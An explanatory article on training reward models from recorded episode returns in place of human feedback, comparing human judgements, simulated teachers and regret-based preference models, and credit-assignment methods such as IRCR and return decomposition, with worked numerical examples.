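# Reward models trained on returns as substitutes for human feedback in reinforcement learning

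## Returns, reward models and the shortage of human judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring how well it does with a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Most tasks that people care about have no such rules, so a common remedy is to ask people which behaviour they prefer, train a model on their answers, and use that model (a reward model) to compute the reward.

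Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, but records of how earlier attempts turned out can be plentiful. A robotics laboratory, for example, may hold thousands of recordings, each labelled with whether the robot succeeded. A model trained to predict those outcomes can supply the reward in place of a person. The practice has no settled name, but "return-trained reward model" fairly describes what it produces.

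### A robot, a cup and a shelf

A robot arm, for example, might have to put a cup on a shelf. Ten times a second, it receives a camera image and its joint positions (together, the state) and sends a command to its motors (the action). One complete attempt is an episode, so a 20-second episode has 200 steps. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the robot chooses its actions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines it as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions.

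The reward $r_t$ is the number for step $t$. A simple choice for the cup is 1 at the moment it comes to rest on the shelf and 0 at every other step. The return is the reward added up from a given moment onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The return counted from the first step is that of the whole episode, while counting from a later step gives only the return still to come. The two can differ a good deal. For example, once the cup is standing on the shelf, the episode's return is 1 but the return still to come is 0.

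The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cup reaches the shelf 149 steps after the start, the return is about 0.22 from the first step and about 0.82 from 20 steps before success. If $\gamma = 1$, rewards are not discounted and both returns are 1.

A value function gives the expected return from a state when a given policy acts from there onwards, $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. Suppose the robot is holding the cup above the table. A good policy might go on to shelve it eight times in ten and a poor one three times in ten, so without discounting the state's value is 0.8 under the first policy and 0.3 under the second.

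Stored experience means the saved episodes and their returns. The data-collecting policy is whatever produced the episodes, often a mixture of several policies and some people steering the arm by hand.

### How much judging people can do

A person could in principle watch the robot and score every step. Ten thousand attempts at the cup would need two million scores.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human reward prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and trained a reward model on the choices. An average comparison took three to five seconds. Training used about 700 comparisons for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari video games, which were played for 50 million steps. An Atari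 clip covered 25 steps, so the contractors saw at most 275,000 steps, or roughly half of one per cent. At three seconds a step, judging all 50 million would have taken some 41,700 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. Showing single frames instead of clips would not have saved much time per judgement, because raters needed a while just to understand a short clip.

On these tasks, the reward model nearly removed the shortage of human judgements. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about 36 dollars in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about 25 dollars in computing. But viewers of these games can usually tell within a second or two whether things are going well.

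Open-ended tasks needed far more human judgements. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents to follow people's instructions in a simulated house. Raters watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent moved towards its goal or away from it. The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 30,000 hours of recordings. A rater left only about 14 marks per episode, one every 21 seconds, and most episodes had a single rater.

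The team could not simply write a program to do the scoring. Their example was the request "to set a cup down near you". People can word this request in many ways, and an agent can fulfil it in many ways. The colour of the cup should make no difference, and "near" has no fixed distance.

Human judgements are still expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference in 2026 costs about one dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement by a language model costs less than one cent. Language model judgements are therefore a serious alternative to returns wherever a model can assess the behaviour. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has much noise and little bias, while language model feedback has little noise and much bias, so its errors are systematic and harder to average away.

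### From stored episodes to a reward

The substitution of returns for judgements has four steps.

1. Store the episodes. For the cup, this means saving the images, joint positions and motor commands of every attempt, failures included. Recordings of successes alone would give a model nothing to set a bad grasp against.
2. Attach a return to each one. The simplest is 1 if the cup ended on the shelf and 0 if it did not. A designer who wants a target for every moment computes the return still to come at each step.
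3. Train a predictor. A network $f$ takes a recorded input $x_i$ (a state, a state and an action, or a whole episode) and training adjusts it to make the squared error $\sum_i (f(x_i) - G_i)^2$ small.
4. Use the predictor's output as the reward for a new policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then raises that output, and the designer goes on measuring real returns as a check, because a policy can push up a learned score while the task itself goes worse.

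When every new episode comes with its own return, the obvious first thing to try is training on that return directly. A reward model helps when the return comes too late to be of much use. For example, a single reward of 1 after 200 steps gives little indication of which steps led to it. A model also helps when the person or system that measured the old episodes is not available for the new ones.

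There is some evidence that earlier credit helps. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues trained one reward model on 1,400 artificial comparisons, each computed from the task's true reward. Agents trained on that model did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues guessed that the model gave positive reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

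The same work included an early return-trained model as a side experiment. The researchers replaced comparisons with the true total reward of each clip and fitted the model to it by squared error. On the simulated robots this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to fit. On Atari, where the rewards were clipped to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. The total reward of a clip lasting a second or two is much easier to predict than the outcome of a long episode, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the targets' scale than about the effect of long delays.

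### Three models that are easy to confuse

A reward model trained on human judgements, a model trained to imitate one person's feedback and a model trained on returns differ in their training targets. All three can use the same network design, and each outputs a number that a policy can maximise.

Models of human judgement mostly learn from comparisons. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

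$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters here, so the zero point is arbitrary, whereas a predicted return has a fixed scale. The Interactive Agents Team adapted the formula to moments within one episode, treating a positive mark between two moments as the rater's preference for the later one. The reward for each step was the change in the model's score.

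Such a model can stand in for human raters. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores two responses to a prompt, converts the scores into a probability with the same formula and samples a simulated choice from it. The experiments used 200,000 training prompts. Simulating these choices requires no new human judgements, but the reward model learned from real human feedback.

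Some reward models have the narrower aim of copying one person's feedback. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 volunteers trained agents in real time on three simple games. Each volunteer moved a mouse over a window to show approval or disapproval, and the system recorded a value at every decision, which shows that people can score every step for at least ten minutes. Meanwhile, a network learned to predict that volunteer's values from the state and the action, with one trajectory in five held out to guard against overfitting. The network then gave the feedback in the volunteer's place for another ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues report success rates up to 30 per cent higher than a reinforcement learning baseline. However, this result compares whole systems, and the GUIDE agents also trained on direct human feedback, so it is weak evidence of how accurately the networks copied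 the volunteers.

A return-trained reward model learns to predict returns rather than human judgements. In work on language models, it most resembles the outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution will end in a correct answer, and the value function. Lambert distinguishes these two by the source of their targets. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled results, while a value function normally learns from new attempts by the policy being trained, so its targets change as the policy does. A return-trained reward model also learns from a fixed dataset, so its predictions of future return depend on the policy that collected the data.

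Suppose the robot gets the cup onto the shelf by dragging it up the wall and scratching the paint. A model of human judgements would probably give this a low score if raters had seen similar attempts and disliked them. A model that copies one trainer would score it as that trainer tended to, and would reproduce any personal dislike of slow movements. A model trained on a return of 1 for getting the cup onto the shelf would score it about as highly as a clean placement.

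### Where returns come from

A programmed score is the most familiar source. In the bowling game that Zhang and colleagues used, the reward for each roll is the number of pins hit. People have to decide what to count and write the code, but the program can then score every roll without them. For the cup, a programmer might subtract the distance between cup and shelf from the score at every step, and would then have to choose how heavily to penalise a dropped cup relative to each centimetre of distance.

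With a success label, a person looks at the end of each attempt and records whether it succeeded. This takes one judgement per attempt, where step-by-step scoring would take 200, but ten thousand attempts still need ten thousand human judgements. In simple cases, a script can replace the person. The Interactive Agents Team wrote such scripts to test their agents on instructions like putting one named object next to another, and found that the scripts took significant effort to create and that their detection was brittle.

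Elapsed time can be measured without human judgement. In two of the games in *GUIDE*, the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 on reaching its target, so a faster episode has a higher return. But people still decide when an episode ends, and that decision can carry a lot of information. Christiano and colleagues noticed that standard simulations end an episode when the robot falls over, which tells the agent something about the task even if it never sees a reward. They removed these endings so that human feedback would be the agent's only guidance. A return based on episode length relies on the same kind of knowledge they removed.

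In mathematics and similar work, a program can score a solution by comparing its last line with a reference answer and giving 1 or 0. In the outcome reward models that Lambert describes, training copies this label onto every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) of the solution, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number is labelled 1 throughout. The checking is automatic, but Lambert counts ground-truth labels, here the correct answers, among the things that still require human work.

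### What the return leaves out

A return-trained model can learn only what the return measures. The function that minimizes the squared error is the average return given the input, $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid x]$, over the stored experience. If clean placements and wall-scratching ones are followed by the same average return, the best possible model gives them the same score, and a larger network or more episodes of the same kind won't separate them. The model might give scratching a lower score if scratched walls happened to occur alongside dropped cups in the recordings. It would then be using the scratch as a sign of failure, and the penalty would vanish with a policy that scratched the wall but never dropped anything.

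A return can depend on things people cannot see in a video, such as the large motor torques that the standard simulated-robot tasks penalise. Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because they made the scores a poor match for human preferences. Conversely, volunteers in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to episodes with similar returns.

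The gap can matter a great deal once a policy has trained on such a score. The Interactive Agents Team also trained agents directly on the output of their scripts. These agents performed well on the scripted tasks but struggled when real people gave the instructions. This training used no reward model, so the fault lay in what the scripts measured, and a reward model that predicted their output perfectly would have had the same fault. The remedy is to change the return. For the cup, one could subtract a penalty for force against the wall and recompute the returns for the stored episodes, but only if the recordings include the force.

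## Deciding whether a return can stand for a human judgement

Before training anything, a designer has to decide whether people would rank the stored episodes in the order of their returns. If so, the return can replace their judgement without much loss, at least for behaviour like that in the episodes. Otherwise, the designer needs to change the return first.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and video games, and much of it is circular because researchers often compute the judgements from returns instead of asking people. They do this because comparing training methods takes thousands of judgements. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-based algorithms on people other than themselves.

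### Turning returns into simulated judgements

The simplest simulated judge adds up the true rewards in two clips and prefers the clip with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues used one like this for their artificial comparisons. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, made the judge less perfect. Their simulated teacher prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ with probability

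$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^j\right)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula for clips of $H$ steps, with true rewards in place of learned scores. With $\gamma = 1$ it reduces to the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\beta \Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two returns. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the higher return. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its error rate falls toward zero.

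Suppose one attempt at shelving the cup has a return of 1 and another has a return of 0. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ prefers the successful attempt 73 per cent of the time, and one with $\beta = 5$ prefers it 99 per cent of the time. Multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5, so the amount of human error that a given $\beta$ represents depends on the units of the reward.

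The factor $\gamma$ works backwards here compared with the usual discount. It shrinks the weight of early steps, to imitate a viewer who mostly remembers how a clip ended. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step of a 50-step clip has less than a hundredth of the weight of the last. Lee and colleagues tested a perfect teacher and five flawed ones, each with a single departure from the perfect setting:

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
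|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$ | Always picks the higher return |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Picks at random, with the probabilities in the formula |
| Mistake | 10% error rate | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | Minimum return | Gives no answer if both clips fall below the minimum |
| Equal | Minimum difference | Declares a tie if the returns are too close |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Gives late steps more weight |

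Stoc errs mostly on close pairs, while Mistake errs as often when one clip is far better as when the two are close. Christiano and colleagues allowed for the second kind of error when they fitted their reward model to real people's answers. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person responds at random, because people's error rate does not fall to zero as the difference between clips grows.

Lee and colleagues ran two training algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, so even random errors can harm training. On the harder walking task, the teachers that skipped poor pairs or declared ties were more useful than the Oracle. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single flaw may match real human behaviour. A more basic limit is that every teacher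 in the table starts from the return, so none of them can penalise a scratched wall that the return ignores. An algorithm that succeeds with these teachers can recover a return from noisy comparisons, but its success is not evidence that people would have ranked the clips that way.

Simulated ratings have the same limit. The usual method divides the range of returns into bins and gives every clip in a bin the same rating. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used ten bins of equal width, so if returns ran from 0 to 100, a clip with a return of 37 would get 4 out of 10. For the cup, where whole episodes have a return of either 0 or 1, only the lowest and highest ratings would occur. Metz and colleagues also derived comparisons from the same returns, and left out pairs whose returns differed by less than a tenth of the standard deviation. Such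 a filter removes the pairs that a person would have to judge by something other than the return.

### Real people on the same tasks

In the best-known comparison of people with return-based judges, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents on human comparisons and on comparisons computed from returns, then measured both sets of agents by the true reward. On the eight simulated-robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as computed ones to equally efficient. On the seven Atari games, they usually worked about as well as the same number of computed comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer, which makes 5,500 human comparisons equivalent to about 3,300 computed ones.

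In two tasks, human judgements departed from the clips' returns yet produced agents with higher returns than computed comparisons did. In Ant, which simulates a four-legged robot, contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it seldom receives a reward and computed comparisons provide little information. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

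In Qbert, a game in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour, an agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because people find short clips of the game confusing. Comparisons based on returns avoid this problem because they are calculated directly from the reward.

These results compare a single run per task with human feedback to averages of three or five runs with computed feedback, so small differences mean little. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The instructions came close to stating the reward. Contractors judging the one-legged Hopper were told to look first at how far the robot moved to the right and to use its height as a tie-breaker. In the Atari games, they were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Anyone following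 those rules is estimating the clip's return by eye. The experiment is good evidence that people can apply a stated criterion to short clips, but much weaker evidence of what they would have preferred without one.

### Different ratings for similar returns

In the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight participants watched clips of simulated robots and rated them on scales they chose themselves, which had from 4 to 12 levels. Seven rated Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, and six rated Hopper. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings per participant and task, using their R4 method. R4 takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted return and penalises the squared difference between rank and rating.

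Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, but the Reacher policies trained from their ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained from simulated ratings.

The paper scored both policies by the environment's return, which had also generated the simulated ratings. This favours the simulated ratings and can't show whether people would have preferred the policies trained on human ratings. A small gap between the two scores also doesn't mean that either policy was good. The Reacher policies trained on human ratings finished with an average return of about −27.7, while the clips in the dataset averaged about −13.3. If the paper computed both figures in the same way, the policies ended up worse than the average clip that people had rated.

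The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. They included a preference for slow, controlled movements and a rough ranking of behaviour in Reacher, from staying near the target throughout (best) to never approaching it (worst). A participant who followed this ranking could disagree with the return without expressing a personal preference.

The paper also analyses noisy ratings, and the analysis helps to explain how so much disagreement can do so little damage. Let $c$ be the rating of a clip, $\mu$ its average over the rater's inconsistencies, and $\hat{R}$ the rank from the reward model. For a given clip,

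$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{R} - c)^2\right] = (\hat{R} - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The model affects only the first term, so training pulls the rank towards the average rating. The model will still learn the right order when individual ratings are often in the wrong order, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. The derivation ignores the fact that noisy ratings also change which clips training draws together. Scattered disagreement between people and returns is therefore fairly harmless, but a consistent preference for clips with lower returns is harmful because it moves $\mu$.

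Some of the scatter arises because the same person scores similar behaviour differently at different times. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed feedback from the 50 volunteers who had trained game-playing agents in the GUIDE study. They used a pretrained vision network to convert the images from each short stretch of play into numerical descriptions, then plotted the stretches so that similar ones lay close together. Neighbouring points often had very different scores. Among examples at least 100 steps apart, they also found nearly identical behaviour that the same volunteer had scored very differently. They think this happens because standards shift, so that a volunteer who at first approves of an agent that merely explores later expects it to head for the goal.

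This evidence is visual, and Ji and Chen did not calculate a rate of agreement from it. Each stretch also covered only three images, but the volunteer had seen everything that came before them. Walking into an empty room is sensible the first time but pointless the third, even if the three images look the same each time. Some of the apparent inconsistency could therefore be good judgement based on earlier events that the plots don't show.

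Ji and Chen's remedy suggests that judgements made close together are more reliable. They turned ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, into 45 comparisons, counting differences below 5 per cent of the scale as ties. With data from the 15 volunteers who scored highest on cognitive tests, reward models trained on these comparisons beat models trained on the raw scores in all three games. With data from all 50 volunteers, the comparisons did slightly worse than the raw scores in one game. Ji and Chen then had the 50 volunteers' reward models vote on each pair, which gave the best results for both groups. In the two games for which experts had designed a detailed reward, the voted version also beat that reward. A single person's scores from one long session are a poor standard for checking a return.

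### Return or regret

A return can also fail to rank clips when rewards are sparse, because many clips then have the same return. If a 20-second attempt at the cup is divided into ten two-second clips, at most one includes the rewarded moment. At least nine have a return of 0, whether the robot is lifting the cup carefully or knocking it over. A viewer would still rank the careful lift higher, because it leaves the robot better placed. Metz and colleagues call the return of a clip uninformative in many tasks with sparse rewards, and give Atari games as the example.

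Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, build this idea into a different account of what people judge. They propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the clip that loses less compared with the best possible behaviour. Write $V^*(s)$ for the return that an optimal policy would collect from state $s$. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_H$ is

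$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t + V^*(s_H)\right)$$

Regret is the return achievable from the start of a clip, minus the sum of the return collected during the clip and the return still achievable from its end. Optimal behaviour has a regret of 0, and any avoidable loss makes the regret positive. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between return and regret with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because only the scrape has been penalised so far, but the second has the lower regret.

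A small example gives numbers to check. Suppose each step costs 1 and entering the goal pays 10.

- Clip A starts one step from the goal and wanders, taking three steps to enter it. Its return is $-3 + 10 = 7$. Going straight in would have earned $-1 + 10 = 9$, and nothing more is available after the goal, so the regret is $9 - (7 + 0) = 2$.
- Clip B starts ten steps from the goal and takes three steps directly towards it. Its return is $-3$. The best achievable return was $-10 + 10 = 0$ at the start and is $-7 + 10 = 3$ at the end, so the regret is $0 - (-3 + 3) = 0$.

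Putting the returns into the logistic formula gives a probability of more than 99.99 per cent that a person prefers A. Putting in the regrets, with the lower one favoured, gives an 88 per cent probability that the same person prefers B. Either answer seems natural, because someone asked which clip has the better outcome would pick A, where the agent reaches the goal, while someone asked which agent is acting more sensibly would pick B. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard, and that training or the interface design can push them towards one. The Atari instructions of Christiano and colleagues pushed people towards the return.

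Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world, where an agent moves from square to square, and found that the regret account predicted them better than the return account. Reward functions learned under the regret account also led to policies that matched human interests better. This is direct evidence against treating clip returns as human preferences, but it comes from one kind of task with predictable moves, where people can readily see what the best move would have been. The regret account depends on viewers being able to see this, and someone who doesn't know how a good surgeon holds a needle won't notice that a poor grip is a mistake.

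Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward function with the right optimal policies, but that comparisons based on return sometimes do not. One failure arises when episodes can differ in length. In the example, adding 2 to every step's reward raises both clips' returns by 6, so every comparison between three-step clips stays the same. But each step's reward changes from −1 to 1, so without discounting an agent would do best never to enter the goal. A reward model fitted to the returns themselves avoids this failure, because clip B's target is −3 and a prediction of 3 would count as an error.

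Rankings by return and by regret conflict much less for whole episodes. If two episodes start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, then $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both and $V^*(s_H)$ is 0, so the higher return always has the lower regret. The rankings can still conflict when the starting points differ. Had clip B continued optimally to the goal, its return would have been 0, still below A's 7, only because it started further away. Similarly, a robot that has to fetch the cup from the far end of the table gets a lower return if the reward penalises time. A designer can either limit comparisons to episodes with similar starts or subtract from each return an estimate of the best return achievable from that start.

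Return and regret also differ when luck affects the outcome. A careless throw that happens to land the cup on the shelf has a return of 1, while a careful placement that fails because someone bumps the shelf has a return of 0. For tasks with chance in them, Knox and colleagues replace the formula above with a sum of $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ over the steps, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The throw's regret then reflects its risk, whether or not the cup lands on the shelf. A model trained on the returns of many throws partly corrects for luck without using regret, because it predicts their average return. However, its predictions still don't distinguish an avoidable failure from one caused by an unlucky start.

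Computing regret requires $V^*$, which nobody has for a real robot. Metz and colleagues instead used the average value estimate of four well-trained agents. On simulated-robot tasks with little randomness, the resulting measure was almost the same as the negative of the clip's return. They thought it was more promising for sparse tasks, where it can distinguish clips with equal returns. Their experiments involved no human raters, so they don't show which measure is closer to human judgement.

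### A check to run first

A designer can measure how well returns match human judgement by having people rank a sample of stored episodes. Comparing two at a time is probably easiest, since Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Each pair should contain whole episodes with similar starts, and the pairs should cover the full range of returns, including some with nearly equal returns. The raters should know the purpose of the task but not the scoring rule, or the check will measure how well they apply the rule. For written mathematics, people could rank whole solutions or label single steps, and the designer could compare the results with the final-answer score.

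At least two people should judge every pair, and each should judge some pairs again later. The designer can then work out how often a person agrees with the order of the returns, how often two people agree with each other, and how often a person agrees with their own earlier answer. Watching 200 pairs of 20-second episodes takes each person a little over two hours. With that many pairs, an agreement rate near 80 per cent would be uncertain by five or six percentage points either way.

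How often people agree with a return is hard to interpret without knowing how often they agree with each other. Suppose people share a ranking, and each person independently judges 90 per cent of pairs in line with it. Two people will then agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ per cent of pairs. A return that matched the shared ranking perfectly would agree with each person on 90 per cent of pairs, more often than they agree with each other. A return that agreed with each person on 82 per cent would be about as reliable as another rater. At 60 per cent, it would match the shared ranking on only about 63 per cent of pairs, not much better than chance. Real raters share some of their mistakes, so these figures can help interpret the results but do not set a pass mark.

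When outcomes depend partly on luck, judging the return by single episodes will make it seem a worse substitute for human judgement than it is, because a model trained on returns would average over many episodes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how similarly two reward functions rank a set of episodes. Once the model is trained, the same coefficient could be used for a second comparison, between the model's ranking of episodes and their ranking by return.

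Rankings also don't test the spacing of the returns. Suppose a dropped cup scores 0, a cup left on the table scores 1 and a shelved cup scores 10. A policy that shelves half the cups and drops the other half averages 5, so it beats a policy that leaves every cup on the table. If a cup left on the table scored 9 instead, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but the second policy would win. To test the spacing, the designer can show raters two batches of ten episodes and ask which robot they would rather have.

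The check covers only recorded behaviour, and a policy trained on a fixed reward model can move well outside it, as Christiano and colleagues saw when their agents began to behave bizarrely. Within the recordings, the most useful pairs are those on which the raters agree with each other but disagree with the return. The designer should watch these pairs and look for what the return left out. Average agreement can hide them, because if one attempt in fifty scratches the wall, the raters will agree with the return on most pairs even though they all object to the scratch.

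## Training on the total return of whole episodes

Even if the returns pass that check, the designer has only one number for an episode of 200 steps, while a policy in training needs a reward at every step. Researchers use the term credit assignment for dividing the return among the steps. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that sees every state and action of an episode but only the sum of the rewards. They argue that more detailed feedback is often unavailable, because people asked to score every step may refuse, or lose patience and give lower ratings.

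One way to divide an episode's return among its steps is to give each step the average return of the episodes in which it occurred. Another is to search for per-step rewards that add up to each episode's return. The two methods can rank the same two steps differently, even on a dataset of three episodes.

### Averaging over episodes

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, use averages in a method called Iterative Relative Credit Refinement, or IRCR. The reward for a state-action pair (an action together with the state in which the agent took it) is the mean scaled return of the stored episodes that contain the pair:

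$$\hat r(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)} \sum_{\tau \ni (s,a)} \frac{G(\tau) - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, $G(\tau)$ is its return, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of episodes that contain the state-action pair. $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns so far. Scaling by them keeps the reward between 0 and 1 but has side effects.

Every step in an episode gets the same credit, so steps differ in average credit only because they occur in different episodes. If the robot swings its arm before successful and failed attempts alike, the swing's average credit will be close to the average for all episodes. A firm grip on the cup occurs mostly in successful attempts, so its average will be higher.

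When there are few states and actions, the method can keep a list of returns for every state-action pair. Gangwani and colleagues combine these lists with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

1. At each step, the agent usually takes the action with the highest $Q$ value and sometimes a random one.
2. The program looks up the list for that state and action, scales the returns in it and averages them. An empty list gives a reward of 0.
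3. It moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state.
4. When the episode ends, the program adds its return to the list of every pair that occurred in it, and updates the lowest and highest returns.

An action that nobody has tried therefore gets the same reward as one that has only ever occurred in the worst episode.

A robot's joint positions almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every list would hold a single return. For such tasks, Gangwani and colleagues use a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the algorithm draws random batches. They save each step with the return of its whole episode and scale that return when they draw the step. Each step's reward is then based on one episode instead of an average over many. The network that estimates $Q$ does the averaging, because it has to give similar values to similar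 inputs.

This version doesn't train a reward model. A designer who wants one can fit a network to the same pairs and returns by minimizing squared error, which again leads the network to predict average returns.

Gangwani and colleagues considered computing the averages once, from a fixed set of exploratory episodes, and then training a policy on them. They decided against it because it is hard to collect episodes that cover a large space of states and actions. IRCR instead keeps updating the averages with the agent's new episodes. Someone working from stored experience alone has to compute them from a fixed set of episodes, with the same risk of poor coverage.

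The averages also depend on the policy that collects the data. In a small example in the paper's appendix, an action's average return is 2 when all four possible episodes are equally common, but 2.75 when the policy produces the best episode 70 per cent of the time. Gangwani and colleagues warn that a policy stuck in one region could produce misleading rewards that keep the agent there.

### Fitting rewards that add up

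Return decomposition starts from the assumption that the return is a sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. It fits a reward function $\hat r_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, by minimising the squared difference between the two sides:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(G(\tau) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

The average is over the stored episodes, and $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. When there are few enough pairs to list, no neural network is necessary. Efroni and colleagues make a table $D$ with a row for each episode and a column for each pair, and enter how often the pair occurred. If $G$ is the list of returns, the estimated rewards are

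$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top G$$

This is ordinary linear regression with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large rewards. Without the penalty, the inverse does not exist when the episodes contain too little information to separate the pairs.

Efroni and colleagues prove that an agent can learn well from such estimates if it chooses its own episodes. Its total regret over $K$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the average loss per episode by a factor of about ten. The algorithm with their best bound needs too much computation to run. A practical version draws a random reward function from the plausible range before each episode and acts on it. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of pairs, or about 32 for a thousand pairs. Both algorithms try whatever the estimates leave uncertain, which is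 impossible with a fixed set of recordings.

Treating the return as a sum of rewards works well for returns such as distance covered or time taken, but badly for some others. Suppose the return is 1 if the robot both rinses the cup and shelves it, and 0 otherwise, and the images at the shelf don't show whether the cup is clean. If all four combinations are equally common, the best additive fit predicts 0.75 for doing both, 0.25 for doing either one and −0.25 for doing neither, an error of 0.25 on every episode. Recording in the state whether the robot has rinsed the cup would solve this, because the reward for shelving could then depend on it.

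### Three episodes by both routes

Suppose the stored experience holds three two-step episodes, where each letter stands for a state-action pair. Episode (a, b) has a return of 10, (a, c) has a return of 2, and (d, c) has a return of 0.

| Pair | Returns of its episodes | Mean return | Reward by averaging | Reward by decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10, 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| b | 10 | 10 | 1 | 6.5 |
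| c | 2, 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Averaging puts c above d, and decomposition puts d above c. The decomposition has to satisfy $a+b=10$, $a+c=2$ and $d+c=0$, which is three equations for four unknowns. Any number $t$ gives an exact solution:

$$a = t,\quad b = 10 - t,\quad c = 2 - t,\quad d = t - 2$$

The table shows the solution with the smallest sum of squares, at $t = 3.5$, which is also the limit of the regression formula as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Setting $t = 0$ assigns 2 to c and −2 to d and fits the three episodes equally well, so we can't tell from these episodes which solution is better.

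Some comparisons are the same in every solution. Pair a always beats d by 2, and b always beats c by 8. If the agent always chooses between a and d first and between b and c second, it doesn't matter which solution the training finds. Even the untried episode (d, b) has a predicted return of 8 whatever $t$ is. The ambiguity matters when the agent can choose directly between c and d, or can end the episode after one step. An extra episode consisting of a alone, with a return of 4, would remove the ambiguity by fixing $t$ at 4.

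Averaging has a different weakness. It credits a pair for the steps that happen to follow it. If the return of (d, c) is 3 instead of 0, then d must be better than a by 1, because c follows both and the returns are 3 for (d, c) and 2 for (a, c). But the mean return is still 6 for a and only 3 for d, because b followed a in one of a's two episodes.

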